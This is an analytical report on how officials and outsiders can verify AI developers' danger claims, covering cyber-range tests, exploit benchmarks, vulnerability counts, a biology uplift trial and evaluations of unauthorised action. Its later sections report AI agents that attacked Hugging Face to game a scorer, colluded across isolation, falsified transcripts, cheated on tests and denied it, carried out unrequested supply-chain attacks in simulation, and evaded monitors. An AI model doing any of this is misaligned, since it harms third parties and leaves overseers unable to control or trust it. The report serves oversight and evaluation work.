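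In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn used the same results to argue that the model fell short of the doomsday scenario Anthropic had implied. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* said the model had finished the range in "only" three of ten attempts, while Computing introduced the range test with "More strikingly". Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* described the model as less effective in complex attacks.

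Both readings are partly right. AISI's results were strong evidence that Mythos Preview could do something earlier models could not, but very little evidence about whether it could break into a well-run bank. It was reasonable for people concerned with AI progress to be alarmed and for a bank's security team to wait for a better test.

Some of the sceptical coverage still misread the results. The range is a much longer task than the expert puzzles, and every earlier model had failed it, so scoring 30 per cent on the range and 73 per cent on the puzzles does not show that the model struggles with complex attacks. Quinn also called the Cooling Tower result a "false negative", meaning that the test had missed an ability the model had, but the result was inconclusive because nobody knew in April whether the model had that ability.

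### Testing against defended networks

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and people or systems that respond in real time. In May it was still developing them, and in July it wrote that its ranges lacked these defences. Results from a defended range would matter most to well-protected organisations, but the list of posts on AISI's website in late November, more than seven months after the warning, included none.

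AISI's closest published work, *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, describes how staff used several advanced models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform that had the same monitoring as the real one. The staff assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. One model chained together five steps to reach other users' data, using less than £150 worth of tokens.

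A basic commercial alert system did not flag any of the models' autonomous activity. A more advanced one detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take over credentials. The exercise suggests that models can get past weak monitoring but that better monitoring might catch them. It does not show whether a security team would have stopped the attack in time. AISI did not report which model found the five-step route.

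According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also judged that attacks by current AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. But the centre published that judgement on 30 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, tested advanced AI systems in cyber ranges whose machines had some defences. The systems could alter their attacks to get around these defences, but they left warning signs and struggled with long attacks, and their results varied widely between runs. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

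Defended ranges are harder to design than undefended ones because the result depends on the defenders as well as the model. A model might get past a small company's security software but fail against a bank's overnight security staff. Testers would need to specify what the defenders can see, how quickly they respond and what happens when they catch the model. They should also run the same attack without defences, to tell whether a model failed because it could not carry out the attack or because it was caught.

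### How to run a test of this kind

Before anyone runs the model, an official should decide what question the test is meant to answer. A cyber range can be used to test, for example, whether the model can take over a small, unmonitored company network, starting from one employee's account. The official should also decide in advance which results would support the developer's claim. Otherwise, both the developer and its critics can pick whichever number suits them.

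Testers should compare the model with at least the developer's previous model, rivals' latest models and models that anyone can download. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model it had tested, performed about as well on its ranges as Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. AISI's published comparison did not include ordinary security software or people with normal tools.

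The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same budget, tools and feedback. In the April range test, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Several older models had only five attempts at the full budget, so their averages are less certain.

A test can miss a dangerous ability altogether if its token limit is too low. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, AISI would have reported that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 both failed. In separate work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

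Testers should therefore plot the success rate against the token budget instead of reporting a single score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the line is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. In the April test, for example, Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer checkpoint levelled off before the limit, at a high average that was still short of all 32 steps.

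The choice of token limit can also change how fast models seem to be improving. AISI estimated that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of cyber task the most advanced models could reliably complete from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a test with a low limit can make a new model look closer in ability to its predecessor than it is.

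Results at small budgets are still useful because they show what people with little money could do. McFadyen and colleagues recommend looking at both small and large budgets, since well-funded attackers can pay for much longer runs. Irregular has suggested measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. For example, if each attempt cost $85 and three in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $283. An official can compare that figure with what a criminal would pay a person to do the same job.

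A large budget doesn't guarantee good elicitation. AISI uses a fairly simple set-up and lets the model replace its earlier work with a summary when the record gets too long. A determined attacker might design a better set-up. AISI also told models when they had solved a task, which could have raised their scores. Telling them seems reasonable for hacking tasks, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked.

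Before a test, officials should also ask what they would learn if the model failed. When GLM-5.2 stalled after step 11 of The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked a particular hacking skill or could not sustain a long plan. Testers can learn more by restarting a model just past the point where it got stuck. On Cooling Tower, AISI could have started Mythos Preview at the industrial equipment to test that part separately.

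Models sometimes fail tests for reasons unrelated to ability, such as faulty tools or a refusal to do the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 records of models at work that found both problems.

A test can also be too easy. In May, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-format tasks on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. When two models score close to 100 per cent, the test can't show which is better or by how much. In April, Mythos Preview scored about the same as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the two easiest levels, so an official who saw only those levels could have concluded that it was no better than those models. Testers need some tasks that the best available model still fails.

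Finally, testers have to check that the successes are genuine. Every model AISI examined for cheating sometimes tried forbidden shortcuts, such as searching the internet for solutions, so AISI reviews the test records by hand before it publishes results. CAISI has built a tool to search its records for cheating. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so even a carefully checked result may not predict how they would behave outside the test.

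## Checking a claim without access to the model

Most officials and everyone outside government have to judge a danger claim without running the model. They can use benchmark scores, public records of software flaws, accounts from the people who fix those flaws, and experiments with other models. Epoch AI gathered this evidence for Claude Mythos Preview in a review dated 11 June 2026, nine weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

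Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and building exploits for them, and Epoch judged the two abilities separately. Finding a flaw means noticing, for example, that a program copies more data into a piece of memory than will fit. Building an exploit means working out an input that uses this mistake to cause a crash or take control of the machine. Epoch concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws.

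### Building exploits

Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Mythos Preview was probably further ahead, but the intervals overlap and the size of the gap is uncertain.

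An official can also use the index to estimate how much time a delay might give defenders. If Anthropic's rivals had merely kept to the trend, one of them would have caught up around November 2026 (the full interval runs from July 2026 to May 2027). GPT-5.5 was already ahead of the trend, so the earlier dates are more plausible.

Several older benchmarks were so easy that the best models scored about the same. Two newer, harder ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed larger gaps between those models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's results on both.

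ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, together with the fix for each one. A program scores the exploits. Mythos Preview ran code of its choosing in V8 for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so twice with a proprietary set-up. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them by the intended route, while Claude Opus 4.6 exploited 15.

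Outside researchers led the design of ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but Anthropic ran the Mythos trials itself. It gave its full records to ExploitBench's researchers, who verified the results, but nobody without the model can repeat the runs. The ExploitGym test, unlike ExploitBench, switched off standard security protections, so a success there does not show that the model could beat a fully protected system.

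Several other scores in the index came from developers' own system cards, and Epoch could not confirm the details of one set from the security company XBOW. Much of the evidence used in Epoch's independent analysis was therefore not itself independent.

### Finding flaws

The best models had already mastered every public benchmark Epoch knew of for finding flaws in source code, so Epoch counted published flaws instead. Across 21 organisations, the number rated high or critical was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262 per cent above it in May.

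The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to Anthropic's partners, but spending on finding flaws rose at the same time. Anthropic was giving its partners usage credits, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. If spending had quadrupled by May, a rise from 100 to 362 would mean that the number of flaws found per dollar fell by about 10 per cent. If spending had only doubled, the number per dollar would have risen by about 80 per cent. Epoch had no spending figures to show which was closer to the truth.

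The dates are also a problem, because organisations often publish a flaw weeks after someone finds it. People probably found some of the flaws published in April before the partners had the model. For the same reason, the May count leaves out flaws that the model had found but nobody had yet published.

Testers could settle most of this by having Mythos Preview and an older model search the same versions of several programs with the same tools and budget. Reviewers who did not know which model had written a report would decide which flaws were real and serious. The testers should repeat the comparison at several budgets, because a newer model may do better only on long searches.

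Anyone checking the claim should also count the reviewers' time. Epoch thought Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter. If each report takes an hour to check, reviewers need about 111 hours to confirm 100 real flaws when nine in ten of a model's reports are right, and 1,000 hours when only one in ten is.

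Anthropic has the models and could run this comparison. The closest comparison Epoch found was a private Anthropic benchmark built on open-source programs, on which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5 per cent. That gap is far smaller than the gaps on exploits. *Claude Mythos preview* (2026) also quotes Anthropic's admission in April that existing models such as Opus 4.6 were "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities".

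### Small models and the flaws Anthropic showcased

The most widely cited challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* tested eight small, cheap models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, on two flaws from Anthropic's announcement. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that lets a remote attacker take over a machine. The other flaw, in OpenBSD, was subtler, and only one model worked out the whole problem.

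Mythos Preview had started from a whole codebase, but Fort gave these models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, so they did not have to search for it. He told them that the function handled data from the network and asked them to assess its security. In some tests he added hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number gets too large and wraps around.

Fort acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on how these models would do in a full search. But he argued that a well-designed system narrows the search before the model looks closely at any code, and that Anthropic's system does this too.

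Fort first tested for false alarms using only a short piece of safe Java code that looks dangerous, and several of the cheap models passed. A reader then found that one of them still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models on that function three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. If a model with that error rate searched 10,000 functions, ten of which had a serious flaw, it would produce about 6,660 false alarms along with its ten correct reports. The rate on ordinary code is probably lower, because a repaired function still looks a lot like the flawed one, but somebody would still have to check every report.

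AISLE then built a full scanning system and, according to its *System Over Model*, tested it on both flawed and repaired code. The system reproduced the FreeBSD find with a small OpenAI model for under $100, according to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*. Clearbluejar ran the same system on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run made him less sure that they had. These tests are better evidence than the original one, but anyone who repeats the search after April knows which part of FreeBSD to look in.

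Fort mostly agreed with Anthropic about exploits. The attack on FreeBSD was too large to fit in one message, so Mythos Preview split it across 15. None of Fort's models proposed this, although several proposed other solutions that he did not test. He argued that defenders need reliable discovery and patching much more often than they need exploits. He is right about defenders, but a claim that a model is too dangerous to release concerns what attackers could do with it. Cheng and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had been most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

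### One flaw in curl

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer program used in phones, cars and servers worldwide. He accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview but never received it, and someone else eventually used the model to scan curl for him. He reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the scan covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug.

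Stenberg concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better. He did think AI tools in general were far better than older software at finding flaws.

OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that some experts replied that the scan found little because curl was already very secure. Stenberg noted that earlier tools had removed the easier bugs. But in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced an October release that would fix 22 more. He had brought the release forward because one of them was "rather significant". Some of these may have entered the code after May, though the scan probably missed others. One scan on an unknown budget does not show whether a longer one would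 have found them.

Anthropic scanned curl again in the autumn, through a service for open-source projects, without stating which model it used. Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the company sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities on 5 November. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four, three were not bugs, and the fourth had the problem backwards, so its recommended change would have created the vulnerability.

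Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but only five identified a vulnerability under curl's recently tightened standard. When a developer says that 90 per cent of its model's findings are valid, an official should ask whether "valid" means a real problem or a vulnerability.

### How many flaws people have confirmed and fixed

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. In May, Coopersmith copied some of the first figures to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), so anyone can check what the company claimed then. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives the rest of the May figures. Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

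| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The candidates are the models' findings before anyone has checked them, and the counts include findings from Claude models other than Mythos Preview. By November, six security firms working with Anthropic had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94 per cent, including bugs that other people had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without this check.

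Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmations, though it rises more slowly. In May, according to SecurityWeek, the company attributed the low number of patches partly to the 90 days it gives maintainers to fix a flaw, and said it was probably missing some patches. By November, about one in eight of the reported flaws had a patch. The 90-day window was a weaker explanation by then, although the company had kept adding new reports and many maintainers were overwhelmed.

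Outsiders can also use the November figures to check the total that Anthropic extrapolated in April from 198 reviewed reports. The firms agreed with Claude's severity rating for 88 per cent of the 1,868 findings that Anthropic published in November, almost the same as the 89 per cent in April. They agreed less often when Claude rated a flaw critical, confirming only 170 of 302 such ratings.

The firms rated 1,411 flaws in that set high or critical. Anthropic had confirmed many more flaws than the set contains, so its claim of thousands of serious flaws may well be right, but these ratings had not yet proved it seven months later.

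All these figures concern open-source software, which makes up a large amount of models' training data. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos Preview to do worse on industrial control systems, medical devices and regional banking software, unless the attacker already knew those systems well. An official responsible for a power grid can learn only a little from a count of browser flaws.

### Commitments to undisclosed flaws

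Anthropic has published hashes of documents about undisclosed flaws since April, and its public ledger contained 7,349 hashes by November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company publishes the document behind each hash once the waiting period for that flaw ends. By November it had published dozens of these documents, including the one for the FreeBSD flaw. It has not stated on the dashboard whether it has published the documents behind the hashes in its original post of 7 April.

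The dates in the ledger are weak evidence of when Anthropic had a document, because they come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed the hash. A sceptic would need an old copy of the ledger to confirm when a hash first appeared. A developer could also publish hashes of many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. Anthropic limits this by keeping withdrawn hashes in the ledger, where outsiders can count them. None of this shows which model found a flaw or how much the search cost.

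Outsiders have used the ledger to hold Anthropic to its promises. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that the ledger listed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had mentioned 88 security advisories. Ten flaws were past Anthropic's 90-day disclosure deadline, and the FreeBSD flaw was missing. Garrity also found that several patches were older than Anthropic's reports of the same flaws, so others may have found them without Mythos Preview. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates.

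### Which evidence is most independent

The table ranks the evidence by how little the developer controls it, starting with what it controls most.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Unopened commitments | The developer | That the developer had some document by a certain date |
| Partners' reports | Organisations the developer chose | That skilled defenders find the model useful |
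| Contractors' confirmations | Firms the developer engaged | That the flaws exist |
| Maintainers' confirmations | The people responsible for the software | That the flaws are real, and how serious they are |
| Published fixes | Maintainers, in code that anyone can read | What exactly was wrong |
| Replications | Anyone with another model | Whether that model can do the same |

Epoch collected several partners' reports and warned that the partners were not neutral, because Anthropic had given them free credits. Palo Alto Networks wrote that advanced models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but that statement also covered OpenAI's models, and the company sells security products. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, according to TechRadar's *After one month, most partners have each found hundreds*. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security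 researchers. Its praise is more believable because it added that the model had found no new kinds of flaw.

Maintainers are more independent because they mostly do not owe their position to the developer, and they lose time on every false alarm. But they may be reluctant to call a bug in their own software a vulnerability. A published fix lets other experts judge the bug for themselves. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* described a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library, that let an attacker imitate a bank's website. The maintainers had patched it, but Anthropic was still withholding the details. By November, Anthropic's dashboard listed a critical certificate-forgery flaw in wolfSSL with a public reference number, which let experts look it up and compare the code before and after the fix.

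A replication can be independent of the developer without being neutral. AISLE competes with Anthropic for attention and customers, and its headline result depended on how much help it gave the models. But Fort published his prompts and the models' full answers, which let a reader find the problem with false alarms within two days.

Some claims about a model's ability are easier to check because the result is mathematical. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks that the company's researchers found in July with Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use. Cryptographers can check both attacks without the model, but they cannot tell from the mathematics how much of the work Anthropic's researchers did.

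## Claims that are harder to check: biological weapons, unauthorised action and unreleased models

Hacking is the easiest kind of danger to test. A model either completes an attack on one of AISI's practice systems or fails, and the testers can repeat the attempt without hurting anyone.

Developers also warn that their models could help people make biological weapons or could act against instructions. Testers cannot safely have someone build a biological weapon to measure how much a model helps. A model that follows its instructions in a test may still disregard them in real use. Some warnings concern models that only the developer's staff have used, so outsiders cannot test them.

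### Biological weapons

Testers can't run the decisive experiment, which would be to give a model to people who want to make a biological weapon and count how many more succeed than without it, because each success would be a real weapon. They rely on substitutes, and the cheapest is a written exam. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models already beat experts on exams about laboratory procedures and how to troubleshoot them. Other studies have volunteers plan an experiment on paper, with or without a model. Neither method shows whether a beginner can carry out the procedure successfully in a laboratory.

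Hong and colleagues came closer by having beginners do real laboratory work with a harmless stand-in. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges did not know which participants had access to AI.

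Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 per cent interval for the AI group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would have had only about a 30 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. An 80 per cent chance would have required more than 500 people.

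Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, and the interval still includes 1, which would mean no benefit. However, participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which suggests that the models gave some help. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

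The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 failed even with AI. It is weak evidence about 2026 models, because exam scores exaggerated how useful the older models were in the laboratory, so nobody can infer from a newer model's higher scores how much more it would help. No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. An official who ordered one after a warning would probably wait months for the results, since Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session.

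Developers therefore have to judge biological danger from partial evidence, and the wording of their thresholds matters. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Both statements can be true if the model gives such groups a lot of help but not enough to make a novel weapon, though outsiders cannot tell how close it is to that threshold.

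The trial by Hong and colleagues is more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2, because it tested whether beginners could carry out an established procedure. An equivalent trial for CB-2 would require experts to try to invent a new weapon. Officials will probably never see direct evidence on that threshold, so they should ask which experts the developer consulted, whether any of them disagreed, and what test result would have changed the developer's judgement.

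### A danger that OpenAI could not rule out

Even in cybersecurity, a developer may issue a warning before it has finished its tests. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, an unreleased model. The company had reached that view the night before, after a few days of results.

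OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's cybersecurity ability as Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said government agencies and safety organisations would test the model.

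A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a danger is describing the limits of its evidence, which is different from finding that the model is dangerous. A developer that has barely tested a model can rule out very little, so the statement may be true even if the model is harmless. Suppose a developer gives this warning whenever it thinks a model has at least a one in ten chance of being Critical. If its estimates are accurate, as many as nine in ten of its warnings could concern models that are not Critical. The warnings would still be sensible, but an official who read them as findings would usually be wrong. The official should ask how likely the developer thinks the danger is, which tests remain, and what result would rule it out.

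Journalists mostly kept OpenAI's wording. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was slowing the release because it "couldn't rule out the possibility" that Astra was Critical. The context could still mislead readers, though. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) covered the delay alongside a list of things AI models had already done, including an attack on the company Hugging Face in July, although OpenAI had said that Astra took no part in it.

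Congress paid more attention to the attack than to the warning. Nineteen members of the House of Representatives asked on 10 August for hearings with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*, they cited models that had already escaped their test environments and hacked other organisations. The White House has not published its review of Astra, so its view of the danger is unknown.

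On 1 September, 25 days after the first statement, OpenAI replaced that statement with a finding that Astra was its first Critical model (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, the benchmark built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 newer flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

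Outsiders can check the previously unknown flaws once the maintainers publish fixes, but the rest is OpenAI's own assessment. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at the three easier levels and found unknown flaws in widely used software. Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the top level. These results support OpenAI's account of a large advance, but they don't settle whether Astra is Critical, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and gives no number.

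The Critical level measures a model's ability before safeguards, which is easy to miss. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described Astra as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. But OpenAI said in the same announcement that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later with its most advanced cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI thus held Astra back until it was sure about the danger.

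An official who accepted the finding would then need to check the safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A high refusal rate alone is not much reassurance, because a user can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This calculation is only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

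### Whether a model will act without permission

A model takes an unauthorised action when it does something its user or developer did not permit, such as breaking into a computer that is not part of its task. Testers can check for an ability by trying to get the model to use it, but to check for unauthorised action they have to measure how often the model does something nobody asked for. That frequency depends heavily on the situation, so two careful tests can produce opposite results.

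OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, on the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test during which its models had attacked Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent and zero for what seems to be the same test or a close variant.

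In a different test, AISI gave Astra difficult hacking tasks on which earlier attempts had failed and made internet access appear to be available by accident, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Other AI models simulated the results of Astra's actions, so it could not reach a real network or harm anyone. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems depend on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The Next Web gave the rates and noted that OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

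| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went after planted targets outside the task | 56% | 0% |
| AISI: carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results may be accurate. OpenAI based its test on an incident it had just studied and was working to prevent, so Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of misbehaviour without becoming more restrained in general. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, makes this argument and calls the approach "whack-a-mole". It points out that Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was much smaller in OpenAI's own tests of realistic office work. In one of these tests, a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

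Another possible explanation is that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted supply-chain attacks more than 6.3 per cent of the time but sometimes lacked the hacking skill to complete them. The results also may not hold in real life, because in AISI's simulation another model decided whether each action worked. Officials should ask for the number of attempts as well as successes, and for results from several kinds of situation that the developer had not seen before training.

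Testers also have to establish what the model was told. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in July AISI documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during hacking tests with access to the real internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The actions included attempts to create false online identities and to put malicious code into a public software project. But AISI had not explicitly told the models how they could use the internet, and OpenAI noted that AISI considered this a possible cause. A person in the same position would know not to do most of these things, though a developer could still fairly ask AISI to repeat the test with clear instructions.

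Asking the model afterwards what it did does not help much. In a separate study of cheating on hacking tests, AISI found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that models often failed to admit cheating when questioned. Investigators therefore prefer to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that this method was becoming less reliable. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. That launch-day admission deserves more weight than OpenAI's praise for Astra's behaviour.

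### What METR could verify at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gave outsiders a rare chance to investigate unauthorised action from inside an AI company. OpenAI had been running a hacking test on many agents, which are copies of its models that work on their own. Some used GPT-5.6 Sol and others used an unreleased model. Two people from METR, which tests AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened.

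METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirmed the scale of the incident. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

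OpenAI chose the dates that METR's investigation would cover and excluded earlier incidents, the company's own inquiry and its planned fixes. It could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admitted that it had considered whether its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

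The investigators depended on how much OpenAI chose to show them. They had planned to stay two days, but the company invited them back twice and supplied a fuller set of records after they pointed out gaps. They learned only on the third visit that a word they thought referred to a phase of the agents' project was one agent's name. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to read, so they had to hand much of the analysis to what METR called "often-unreliable AI agents".

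In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents made it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. The falsifications METR saw were small, but because agents can falsify transcripts, investigators should compare them with records from systems the model cannot alter, such as network logs.

Despite these limits, METR's work is much better evidence than OpenAI's word alone. It shows what the agents did, but not why training produced models that behave this way or whether OpenAI's fixes will work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for inquiries that trace such behaviour to its causes in training, which it thinks could take weeks or months. One reader of the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected that OpenAI had demanded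 very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted a law giving investigators the kind of access the US transport safety board has after a crash.

### Warnings about models nobody outside has seen

Outsiders have much less evidence when a worrying model stays inside the company and no attack reveals it. On 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model.

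Shelving a finished product loses sales, and OpenAI did not draw attention to it, so the decision is hard to explain as advertising and suggests that the company was seriously worried. But the public cannot tell how often the model exceeded its scope, how serious the cases were, or whether it was worse than GPT-6 Astra or had merely faced harder tests. OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing the results and letting AISI test the model in the simulation that Astra had already been through.

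Employees gave a broader warning. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources, who said that some models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

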